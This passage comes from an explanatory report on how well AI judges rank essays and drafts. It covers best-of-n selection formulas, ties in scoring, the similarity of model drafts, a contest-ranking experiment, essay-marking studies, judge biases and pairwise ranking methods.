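| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Each judge's recovery is within six points of the formula's prediction, which is pretty good for a formula that ignores ties and assumes bell curves. The formula also worked on 512 maths problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, so quality can't follow a bell curve. The within-prompt correlation there was 0.30 and recovery was 30%.

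The formula did badly in the test most like an essay search. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%. With 24 prompts, this could easily be chance. But when Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano against GPT-5.2's scores in another experiment, the correlation was again 0.29 and recovery was 2%. A judge can get a decent correlation by marking down the bad answers, even if it can't tell which good answer is best.

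The reference scores are a weak point of the study. Landesberg names GPT-5 as the judge in the main test, but *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same set of answers, with GPT-5 supplying the reference scores and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano judging. If these are the same scores, recovery measures agreement with a stronger model rather than with human readers. That would also help explain why GPT-5.2, which is closely related to GPT-5, did so well. The data can still test the formula, which only needs some measure of quality, but they provide little evidence of how well these judges would please readers.

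### What ties cost

The judge in the main test could give any whole number from 0 to 100, but it used only about twenty different values. As a result, 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt got the same score. The highest-scoring answer nearly always tied with at least one other, so best-of-n selection then had to choose among the tied answers at random.

Landesberg gives an example with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the 0.90 answer. A judge that gives all four the same score leaves the choice to chance, which yields about 0.74 on average, even if its scores correctly show that this prompt's answers are better than another prompt's.

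A scale with only twenty values does little harm by itself. In Landesberg's simulation, reducing a continuous scale to twenty steps lowered recovery from 57.6% to 54.9%, while reducing it to five lowered recovery to 40.8%. The real judge probably had so many ties because it used only a few of the twenty values when scoring similar answers to the same prompt. Scoring each answer five times and averaging the scores cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% and raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

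Asking the judge to compare two answers directly helped much more, at least when there were only two to choose from. On 7,000 pairs, separate scores tied 59.8% of the time and gave a recovery of 21.1%. Direct comparison tied 3.9% of the time and raised recovery to 61.2%. The judge could evidently detect many differences that its separate scores didn't show. Where those scores had tied but the reference scores differed, it almost always chose one answer when comparing the two directly, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

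These figures are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs set an ordinary answer against a deliberately bad one. The advantage also disappeared in a stricter best-of-4 test that compared every pair. Recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. Those tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, too few to show that comparing is worse, but someone choosing among sixteen essays shouldn't count on as large a gain as with pairs.

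### Why the usual correlation misleads

People often check a judge by pooling its scores on many prompts and correlating them with true quality. This *global correlation*, which was 0.47 in Landesberg's main test, depends both on how well the judge can tell which prompts have generally better answers and on how well it can tell which answer to a given prompt is best. Only the second ability helps someone choose among sixteen essays on compulsory voting.

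In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in reference scores and 74% of the variation in the judge's scores. These shares imply that agreement about how to rank answers to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the global correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had good answers.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, make the point with simple algebra. Suppose a judge adds the same amount c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x:

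r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x),

where r(x, y) is the judge's original score for answer y. The order of the answers to x doesn't change, so best-of-n picks the same one. But if the answers to many prompts go into one pool, a prompt with a large c(x) can push its answers to the top.

Some essay searches do compare essays on different subjects. A magazine editor or a contest organiser, for example, needs a judge that can tell whether a piece on Joan of Arc beats one on a school. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a judge can be better at comparing answers to the same prompt but worse at comparing answers to different prompts. In one experiment, they trained otherwise matching reward models with and without information about how good each prompt's answers were on average. The model trained without it ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but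 it chose a lower-rated set when the models had to keep the best 30% of answers across all the prompts.

Benchmarks that compare answers to the same prompt avoid this problem, and they can predict best-of-n results quite well. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that, across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-n performance on tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions. Most of those tasks have checkable answers, so this is only indirect evidence about essays.

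### Similar drafts are harder to rank

A judge's within-prompt correlation also depends on the pool. Even if its eyesight stays the same, so to speak, it will look less accurate when the drafts are closer together. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus a random error with standard deviation v. Then

r = s / √(s² + v²).

The judge ranks the drafts well when they vary a lot, because s is then much larger than v. If the drafts are nearly equal, the judge's errors are larger than the differences between them.

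Suppose a judge's scores correlate 0.76 with quality in a pool of varied essays with a spread of 1. The formula then gives a v of about 0.86. If the same judge, with the same errors, ranks sixteen similar drafts with a spread of 0.3, the correlation falls to about 0.33. The judge would pick the better of two varied essays about 77% of the time, but the better of two similar drafts only about 61%.

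The gain falls even faster, because a smaller spread reduces both r and s. With sixteen essays, the gain is 0.76 × 1 × 1.77, or about 1.34 points, in the varied pool and 0.33 × 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.18 points, in the similar pool. The gain is nearly eight times smaller in the similar pool, although the spread is only about three times smaller.

Landesberg's data contain a real example of the same effect. Each prompt also had a deliberately bad fifth answer, which the main test left out. Including it raised the global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at choosing among the four ordinary answers. An essay judge tested on many hopeless submissions may likewise seem much better than it will be at choosing among competent drafts.

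The illustration may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the judge's errors are as large among similar drafts as among varied ones. Some errors come from features that similar drafts share. If a judge overrates formal notation and every draft uses it equally, all the scores rise together and the ranking doesn't change. Measuring how large the errors are among similar drafts requires testing the judge on drafts like the ones it will rank.

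A small spread also doesn't mean that a pool is worse, since the formula gives only the gain over the average. Suppose the AI drafts average 7 out of 10 with a spread of 0.3, and the human submissions average 5 with a spread of 1. With the same judge choosing from sixteen of each, the chosen AI draft would score about 7.2 on average and the chosen submission about 6.3. With a thousand of each, the chosen submission would score about 7.5 and the chosen AI draft about 7.3. These averages are invented, but they show how a large pool of submissions could beat a model that writes better than most of the contributors.

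### How alike a model's drafts are

Most evidence on similarity comes from texts shorter than essays. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts from real users, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. They measured similarity with *embeddings*, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means two lists point in the same direction.

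For the 25 models covered in detail, the average similarity of a model's fifty answers to a prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to different prompts typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Using several models didn't help much, because answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers overstate the sameness. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, so they will look fairly alike even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the sameness.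 But neither team collected human answers to the same prompts, and sixteen people asked about compulsory voting might well repeat one another too.

The reanalysis didn't find models very original. Of 750 metaphors for time from fifteen models, 80.5% used a river. The rest compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and many rarer things. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. If essays on compulsory voting followed the same pattern, about thirteen of sixteen drafts would share a central idea. The judge could pick the best version of that idea but would have few other ideas to choose from.

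None of this measures s, the spread in quality, because drafts that make the same argument can differ a lot in how well they make it, and drafts with different arguments can be equally mediocre. The near-identical marks for GPT-4.1's Estonian exam essays are weak evidence that s can be small. To estimate s directly, someone would need to have several skilled readers grade a set of drafts for the same prompt, then separate the differences between drafts from the disagreements between readers.

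Such disagreements also make judging harder. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each answer. AI judges and reward models tracked the ratings less well when answers were of similar overall quality and the raters disagreed about them. Sixteen competent essays may have no single ranking for a judge to find.

### Making the drafts differ

The simplest way to get more varied drafts is to ask for them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, as measured by embeddings. Someone writing about compulsory voting could ask for one draft that argues from consent, one that starts from the history of Australian elections, and one in the voice of a reluctant supporter.

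Changing how the model picks its words seems to help less. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which lets a model use less likely words but excludes very unlikely ones. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Unusual requests may get more varied answers than ordinary ones. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from sixteen open models. The poems were often repetitive when the form and subject were common, but for especially rare prompts their variety approached that of human poems. The paper concludes that models can write varied poems but tend not to, which is encouraging for anyone selecting from many drafts. It leaves open whether the same holds for essays.

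Another method, Verbalized Sampling, asks the model to write several candidate answers in one reply and state how probable each one is. A program then picks among them at random, weighted by those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this might help because the people whose preferences train chat models tend to favour familiar text, so the models learn to give the typical answer. Asking for a range of answers brings out less typical ones. For an essay, it may take less compute to ask for sixteen theses this way and then write a draft for each.

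People who can retrain or alter a model have more options. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several training methods, including DivPO, which favours answers that are both good and rare. *PRISM* (2026) trains models so that users can get variety when they want it, and reports gains in creative writing without the usual loss of quality. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusts a model's internal weights. Before the adjustment, on a test where models list unrelated words, each model's ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of its output, and models from all three families tested used "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" especially often. The adjustment cut the top ten words' share by about ten percentage points.

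More variety isn't always better, since it is easy to make drafts differ by making some of them bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that too much variety produces random, unhelpful answers. The gain formula shows how much average quality is worth giving up for more variety. In the earlier illustration, sixteen drafts with a spread of 0.3 gave a gain of about 0.18 points. Doubling the spread to 0.6, with the same judging errors, would raise the gain to about 0.61 points. Asking for stranger drafts would help as long as it lowered their average quality by less than about 0.43 points.

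## How well do AI judges rank essays?

AI judges have predicted readers' favourites very well in some tests and done no better than a coin flip in others. The test closest to an essay search is one Philosophy bear ran in June 2026 and described in *I've Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply*. Two Claude models scored 57 entries from the 2025 Astral Codex Ten review contest. Their combined ranking had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the readers'. The models also put four of the sample's five finalists in their top five, which would happen by chance about once in 16,000 random rankings.

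### The review contest experiment

Haiku, the smaller model, read entries in pairs and scored each from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning a typical, competent contest entry. Philosophy bear had first asked it only to name the better entry, but this threw away information, and the order of the two entries affected the result too much. Scoring each entry alone left it unclear whether the model should compare it with the best essays ever written or with those of a school class. In the final version, Philosophy bear paired each essay with ten others, placing it first in five pairings and second in the other five, and averaged its scores. Opus, a larger model, then scored the same pairs, and Philosophy bear averaged the two models' results. Haiku alone cost 5 to 10 cents an essay, and both models together cost about 50 cents.

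The 0.76 is an estimate because Philosophy bear didn't have a full ranking from the readers. The five finalists could have finished in any order, and the bottom twenty were known only to have missed the top fifty. The calculation allows each essay any place within its known range, so it can't test whether the models ordered the finalists correctly.

The readers' ranking is also noisy, since a different set of readers would have given somewhat different scores. The usual correction is

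corrected r = observed r / √R, where R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Here k is the number of readers per essay and ρ is the correlation between two readers' scores. Philosophy bear assumed about 32 readers and a reliability of 0.5, and got a corrected figure of 0.80. That is correct if 0.5 is one reader's correlation with an unlimited crowd, which makes ρ 0.25. If ρ itself is 0.5, the corrected figure is 0.77. Either way, the models predicted the crowd better than a single reader drawn from it would have.

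Philosophy bear is fairly open about the experiment's weaknesses. It was self-published, and the set-up was built in a day. The sample left out every winner and every entry over 8,000 words, so it can't show whether the models would have picked out the Joan of Arc essay that Astral Codex Ten listed first. Some entrants also break the rules by getting friends to vote for them, though this would more likely understate a good judge's skill than exaggerate it.

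Just before publication, Philosophy bear asked Opus to defend its low score for a review called *Zone of Interest* and discovered that the file contained four essays joined together. Fourteen files turned out to be faulty, some because they were cut short. Philosophy bear reran those essays, added two that the first search had missed, and dropped two more faulty ones that were found too late. Any faulty files still in the sample would probably have lowered the correlation.

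A more serious problem is that Philosophy bear decided to average the two models after seeing how each had done alone. Averaging raised the correlation a lot, but with only 57 essays, some of that improvement could be luck. The contest's results might also have been in the models' training data. Philosophy bear thinks this unlikely because automated tools couldn't access the essays, but the results were public, and a model could have learned that a particular review did well without memorizing its text.

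Running the same test on a contest that hasn't finished would settle the question of training data. Philosophy bear promised to do this with the 2026 book review contest and to choose in advance how to combine the models. No result seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

### Predicting votes instead of judging quality

In a second version, Philosophy bear told Opus to predict how each entry would do with Astral Codex Ten's readers rather than judge its quality in the abstract. This raised the correlation to 0.82, without using Haiku. Philosophy bear estimates that these predictions matched a huge crowd's score about as well as the votes of eight random readers would. On the same assumptions, the original pair of models did about as well as five readers.

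The change of question may not explain the improvement, because the new prompt also had Opus write about each entry's likely reception before scoring it, while the old one asked only for scores. The improvement over the original Opus also wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.1, on what Philosophy bear calls the "current best analysis").

The vote-predicting version's scores also seem to reflect a stereotype of the readers. They correlated about 0.35 with how stereotypically masculine another model rated each essay, while the readers' ranking showed no such pattern. Scores from the version that judged quality showed no detectable correlation either. Philosophy bear suspects that asking a judge to predict votes gives better predictions of the contest but worse estimates of an essay's merit. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants reader approval.

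Haiku was slightly more accurate than Opus, and the two disagreed most about strange essays. Opus favored unusual conceits, such as reviewing a religion as if it were a consumer product. The gap between the two models had a correlation of 0.55 with a rating of how weird each conceit was. Opus ranked Philosophy bear's own entry, a review of a living friend's soul, just inside the top third, while Haiku ranked it near the bottom quarter. Readers were moderately closer to Opus on conceits, but closer to Haiku on experiments with form.

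### School writing, Reddit stories and a residency

A much larger test comes from No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools and offers AI judging as part of them. The assessments use comparative judgement, which turns many pairwise comparisons into a single scale. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils in Years 7 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 14) at 177 English-style secondary schools in the UK. Teachers made 133,983 choices, and the AI judges agreed with 83% of them. The company says its human judges typically agree with each other at about the same rate.

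Most of the disagreements were small. On a scale from about 300 to 700, half were between pieces 15 points apart or less, and only 324 were between pieces more than 80 points apart. In the largest disagreement, the AI preferred a piece in terrible handwriting that read well once typed out, and the company concluded that the teacher had made the mistake.

These figures come from a provider evaluating its own product. Most schools had AI make about 90% of the judgements, so the scale used to measure the size of each disagreement presumably reflects mostly AI verdicts and may make the AI look better than it is. The 83% figure doesn't have this problem, as it compares individual choices directly. But many of those choices are easy, because children in three school years vary greatly in how well they write.

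LitBench, the collection of story pairs introduced earlier, is a harder test. Fein and colleagues tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people answer writing prompts, and counted how often each judge chose the story with more upvotes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best among the off-the-shelf models, at 73%. DeepSeek-R1 got 71%, GPT-4.1 got 70%, and small open models mostly got between 58% and 66%. Fein and colleagues also trained their own judges on other pairs from the forum. The best of these reached 78%, including one built on a model with only 8 billion parameters.

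By the formula in the previous section, judging 73% of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66, and 78% to about 0.77. Those figures are probably a little high for ordinary pairs, because Fein and colleagues left out pairs with similar vote counts. They also removed two easy ways of guessing the winner. The more popular story in each pair is always the newer one, so it can't have won by having more time to collect votes, and longer stories win no more often than shorter ones.

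Upvotes are an imperfect standard because, as Fein and colleagues point out, they also depend on humour, the time of posting and the writer's reputation. When they read fifty pairs themselves, the winners often had a twist or a surprising joke, while many losers felt dry or confusing. A judge trained on such pairs might be good at choosing a humorous essay on compulsory voting but poor at choosing a careful one.

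The Claude ranking of Inkhaven bloggers is less informative because nobody compared it with readers' votes, but it does give some idea of how stable such a ranking is. When the comparisons were repeatedly resampled, the post in nineteenth place stayed in the top twenty 90% of the time, but the post in twentieth place did so only 22% of the time. A day earlier, another resident had used Claude to rank the first week's posts. Five posts that ranked above an essay about the worst poem in the world in that earlier ranking missed the top twenty in the later one, even though the essay came eighteenth. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the two rankings used different methods, but a blogger's place near the top clearly depended on more than the post.

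### Where AI judges do badly

Studies of essay marking are much less encouraging. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six GPT and Llama models grade more than 5,000 essays by school pupils and learners of English. The two sets of school essays each had two human raters, whose agreement with each other was 0.72 on a weighted kappa scale, which counts large disagreements more heavily. No model's agreement with either rater was above 0.30. On the English learners' essays, which had one human score each, the best model reached 0.34.

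The models did better on correlation. Llama 3 had the highest, at 0.57 with one of the two human raters, compared with 0.72 between the raters themselves. Newer models weren't reliably better, and GPT-5 mini scored only about 0.31 to 0.36 across the three sets. Mathew and colleagues used the models without modifying them, and with a single prompt for most of the tests, because they expect most teachers to do the same. Adding two marked examples sometimes helped a little.

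Stronger models have also struggled to mark university work. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. The best rank correlation at Cambridge was 0.67. Agreement was clearly lower at Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, and the best model varied by university. Averaging the three models' marks didn't reliably beat the best single model, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

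One of those shared mistakes was to give weak essays too many marks and strong essays too few. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that every model, on average, marked essays that humans gave 75 several points lower and essays that humans gave 50 several points higher. This matters a great deal to a student on the border of a First, but less in a search for the best essay, because compressing the marks towards the middle doesn't change their order unless it creates ties. Some of the compression may reflect how little the models could tell about each essay, since an uncertain marker can get closer on average by avoiding extreme marks.

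Smaller studies have mixed results. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a study of 50 bioscience essays in which two versions of ChatGPT marked more generously than people and didn't reliably reproduce their judgement. But *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which covers student answers in economics and medicine, reports that on 91 of 103 marking criteria, replacing one human rater with a model didn't lower the group's agreement. Judging one narrow criterion at a time is probably easier than deciding which answer is best overall.

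### The Writing Quality Benchmark

The results most often cited against AI judges come from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025). Its Writing Quality Benchmark combines 4,729 human judgements, mostly by experts, about which of two texts is better written. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 40.9% overall, the reasoning model o1 scored 51.7%, and o3 scored 64.3%. A small judge that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on professional writers' edits of AI prose scored 74.3%.

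The average combines very different results on the benchmark's five parts. The last column shows how Fein and colleagues' best LitBench-trained judge scored on the same material.

| Part | Texts compared | GPT-4o | o3 | Judge trained on edits | Judge trained on LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human against AI | 7.5% | 67.7% | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Art or Artifice | Long texts, AI against AI or human | 56.2% | 85.4% | 80.6% | 47.2% |
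| LAMP-test | AI drafts and edited versions | 37.8% | 41.4% | 72.6% | 47.8% |
| Style Mimic | Human against human | 47.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | AI against AI, judged by a crowd | 55.4% | 59.6% | 51.0% | 53.8% |

GPT-4o scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror because it consistently preferred the AI text. It could tell the two kinds of text apart almost perfectly, so reversing its verdicts would have given 92.5%. The trained judge may have succeeded there largely by recognising AI prose, since an AI detector that doesn't measure quality got 100%. Without Synthetic Mirror, o3 averages 63.5% and the trained judge 67.9%, a much smaller difference than with it included.

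Style Mimic, the part that most resembles a human contest, pairs a passage by an award-winning author with a writing student's imitation of it. o1, o3 and both trained judges got about two-thirds of these pairs right. The LitBench judge, which was trained on similar human writing, did well only on this part and scored close to 50% on everything that included AI text. Anyone who trains a judge on a magazine's past submissions should therefore test it again before using it on AI drafts.

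In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues had 26 professional writers mark which expressions in short pieces of fiction were novel and which didn't fit their context. Leading models identified the novel expressions far better than chance, but were weaker at identifying the ones that didn't fit. On separate data, the models' novelty ratings also agreed with which texts expert writers preferred. This suggests that a judge used in an essay search may be better at detecting a fresh image than at recognizing when it makes no sense in context.

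### What sways the judge

The order of two essays can change an AI judge's verdict. In an earlier test, No More Marking had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare 398 pairs of stories by ten-year-olds, then swapped the order. The swap changed 23% of the decisions, and the model tended to prefer the second story. Even if all its other decisions were right, it would be right only 88.5% of the time with the stories in random order. Human judges have hardly any such bias. In the company's database of more than 37 million of their decisions, they chose the script on the left 51% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, but in 2026 Philosophy bear also found order enough of a problem to balance it in every set of pairings.

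Studies disagree about how length affects AI judges. The University of Cambridge reports that the three 2026 models gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, and that these features influenced the models more than human markers. Mathew and colleagues found nearly the reverse in school essays, where models gave higher marks than people did to short, thin essays and lower marks to long ones with small spelling or grammar mistakes. Human readers can favour length too. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their story pairs for length, the more popular story was the longer one 65% of the time, and a judge trained on the unbalanced pairs learned a strong preference for longer stories. Choosing among drafts that are all about 900 words long avoids most of this length effect.

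An essay's phrasing also affects how AI judges score it. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two open models consistently gave essays with informal or non-native phrasing lower scores than the human reference scores. A contest that used these models could reject a well-argued essay because its author learned English as an adult.

The preference for AI writing is often called self-preference, though it can be broader than a model's preference for its own prose. In one comparison that Chakrabarty and colleagues reproduce, a model rated its own paragraph above one by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate in literature, which could reflect either preference. The high marks that an AI grader gave GPT-4.1's Estonian exam essays could also reflect either one. A general preference for AI prose matters mainly when human and AI essays compete.

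The stated author of a text can affect how an AI judge rates it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), fourteen models judged literary passages by AI and by people, sometimes with the author labels swapped. The models chose the AI passages 25.8 percentage points more often when these were labelled as human-written than when they were correctly labelled as AI-written. In their explanations, the models would also praise a feature under one label and criticise the same feature under the other.

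Reputation also sways AI judges. In *When Evaluating Literary Fiction*, Gemini 3 gave a 450,000-word novel 87 out of 100. When the prompt added that the publisher had rejected the author's other work fourteen times, the grade fell to 35. With shorter pieces, including short essays, changing "published" to "rejected" in the prompt moved grades by 20 to 60 points. The novel's author ran these tests informally, so the exact numbers mean little, but No More Marking found a similar effect. When it added to the prompt two fictitious experts who always backed the weaker story, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 75% of its decisions to agree with them.

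This is one of the easier biases to deal with. Someone can remove the names before judging and introduce every essay to the judge in the same words. A discouraging introduction may still lower all the scores, but the ranking should stay mostly the same.

### How far people agree

When people disagree about essays, that limits how well an AI judge can agree with them. Corsi and colleagues cite older studies of UK universities in which correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 in compulsory psychology courses, and from 0.47 to 0.72 for exam answers marked blind. By the same formula as before, two markers would agree about which of two essays is better in about 66% of pairs if their correlation were 0.47, and in about 88% if it were 0.93.

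Graders can disagree most about the best essays, and a search has to choose from these. In the Estonian exam study, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, one human grader gave full marks to seven of the 764 student essays and the other gave full marks to two. No essay got full marks from both, so the two graders would have picked different winners.

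Some high agreement figures are also less informative than they seem. Saakyan and colleagues' writers had an average kappa of 0.78 on which expressions were novel, using a version of kappa that treats 50% agreement as chance. But the writers called only about 7% of the expressions novel. If each writer had picked 7% at random, they would have agreed on about 87% of expressions, because most would have been left unmarked, and the same kappa would have been 0.74. Professional writers may well share a sense of what is fresh, but this figure is weak evidence that they do.

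### Why the results disagree

Much of the gap between the contest and the marking studies comes from whose scores the judge had to match. Philosophy bear compared the models with the average of many readers, which partly cancels out individual quirks. If one reader's scores correlate 0.5 with the whole crowd's, as the 0.80 figure assumes, the same AI scores would correlate only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 with a single reader's, similar to the disappointing results in the marking studies.

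Correcting for unreliable marks can also raise a judge's correlation. The two raters in Mathew and colleagues' school essays correlated at 0.72, so even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate at only √0.72, or 0.85, with either of them. Llama 3's 0.57 then becomes about 0.67 against an ideal average of many such raters. GPT-5 mini's 0.34 on the same essays becomes only 0.40, so noise in the marks doesn't explain every model's low correlation. For the Cambridge essays, the best model's 0.67 becomes between 0.69 and 0.98, depending on where the markers' agreement falls in the published range of 0.47 to 0.93. The university's marks had also gone through moderation, which probably makes them more reliable and a corrected figure near 0.69 more likely.

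Kappa also falls with scoring differences that don't affect ranking. A judge that scored every essay exactly two points below a teacher would put them in the same order as the teacher but have a lower kappa. This is why Llama 3 could have a kappa of about 0.30 and a correlation of 0.57 with the same rater. Someone choosing the best of sixteen drafts can ignore kappa, because only the order matters.

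In most of the marking studies, the judge marked each essay on its own, while in the more successful tests it saw two texts together. No More Marking started with single marks but gave them up because the models made baffling errors and often disagreed with the human consensus. Philosophy bear thinks that scoring essays on their own is one reason others have had weaker results. However, GPT-4o did badly on the Writing Quality Benchmark, which also shows the judge two texts at once.

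Finally, a varied pool makes a judge look better, as the previous section explained, and 70,000 school scripts vary a lot. But variety doesn't explain everything either, because the models agreed with the markers least at Manchester Metropolitan, where marks varied most (a standard deviation of 11.2, against 8.6 at Cambridge). All the Manchester Metropolitan essays were coursework, while the Cambridge essays came from supervised exams, so the models may be better at judging exam essays than coursework.

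## How should the judge be asked to compare essays?

Someone with sixteen drafts on compulsory voting can ask the judge to mark each draft alone, mark two side by side, name the better of two, or rank a whole batch. Each request gets different information from the same model and can lead to different mistakes.

### Four ways to ask

A pointwise score shows roughly how good a draft is, as well as whether it beats the others. If the best of sixteen gets 4 out of 10, they may all be bad. Pointwise scoring also takes only one call per draft. But judges use the scale crudely. In *RewardBench 2*, chat models rating answers from 1 to 10 often gave the same rating to several of the four answers to a prompt. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) got finer scores by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. A model split evenly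 between 5 and 6 would give 5.5. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

With paired scores, the judge reads two drafts together and marks both. Each draft gives it something to measure the other against, and the gap between the marks shows how much better it rates the winner. Philosophy bear used this format in the contest experiment. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) also found that, when ranking language models, recording the judge's probability that one answer was better gave more accurate estimates than recording only which answer won. But a draft's mark depends on its partner. A decent draft might get 7 beside a muddled one and 5 beside a brilliant one, so each draft needs several partners from across the pool.

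A forced choice shows only which draft the judge prefers. It can reveal small differences that separate marks miss, as in Landesberg's test on pairs, but it also makes the judge pick a winner when there may not be one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers fifty times each. When the models scored the answers separately, the scores within a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of ten. The models still chose winners, but on average 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. For one pair the figure was 56%, which was possible because the models could also declare a tie. Some of these changes may come from the order of the answers, which Yagubyan randomised.

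Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict helps, but it can take many repeats. In Yagubyan's data, it took eleven for the majority verdict to match the fifty-repeat verdict 95% of the time. Repeats also can't remove a bias, because a judge that overrates formal notation will probably do so in every repeat.

Forced choices may also be easier to sway. Tripathi and colleagues had a model rewrite the losing answer in a comparison to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering, without changing its content. This flipped the verdict in about 35% of direct comparisons, compared with about 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer separately. Separate scores may seem steadier partly because a judge giving them misses small differences of every kind. When answers followed their instructions equally well, separate scores tied at least 84% of the time and direct comparisons at most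 7%. But a judge scoring separately could still identify answers that broke the instructions, and it stayed accurate when confident phrasing misled it in direct comparisons. Those instructions concerned formatting, where a confident tone is clearly irrelevant, whereas in an essay it may be part of what readers like.

Ranking a batch is the most efficient way to get many comparisons, since one ranking of eight drafts implies 28 pairwise verdicts. But those verdicts aren't independent, and a draft's place can depend on what else is in the batch. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then swapped one answer for another. The order of the two unchanged answers reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, though some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. Putting each draft into several different batches, in a different position each time, should reduce both problems.

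### Turning verdicts into a ranking

The usual way to combine pairwise verdicts is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives every essay a positive number called its strength. If essays A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B beats C in 6 of 10. The first result makes A's strength 8/2 = 4 times B's, and the second makes B's strength 6/4 = 1.5 times C's. A is therefore 4 × 1.5 = 6 times as strong as C and should beat it with probability 6/7, or about 86%, an estimate that doesn't require the judge to compare the two directly. Elo ratings express strength on a logarithmic scale, where a ratio of 6 is a lead of about 311 points.

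The 86% is uncertain because it rests on few comparisons. Winning 8 of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The model also assumes that one number per essay is enough to explain all the verdicts, and sometimes it isn't. Suppose the judge does compare A with C, and C wins 7 of 10. The verdicts are now circular: A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Over all thirty comparisons, A and C have 11 wins each and B has 8. Bradley-Terry therefore gives A and C equal strengths and predicts that each will win half of the comparisons between them, although C won 7 of 10.

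Circular verdicts are fairly common. Xu and colleagues found them in 4% to 8% of cases when GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from three models, most often when the models were similarly good. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them in 21% to 23% of cases, close to the 25% expected from deciding each comparison by coin flip. Sixteen drafts by one model are likely to be close in quality, so comparing them will probably produce some circular verdicts. Rewording the instructions may not help much, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that six prompt templates tried in earlier work brought only limited improvement.

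A circle among the weakest drafts doesn't matter. If the circle is among the best drafts, they are probably nearly equal by the judge's standards, and a person can read those two or three and choose. They may also be good in different ways, for example if one is the funniest and another has the best argument.

If the judge compares every pair of drafts equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks them in the same order as their win counts, so counting wins is enough to find the winner. The model is useful when drafts have faced different opponents, because it gives more credit for beating strong drafts than for beating weak ones.

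### How many comparisons to buy

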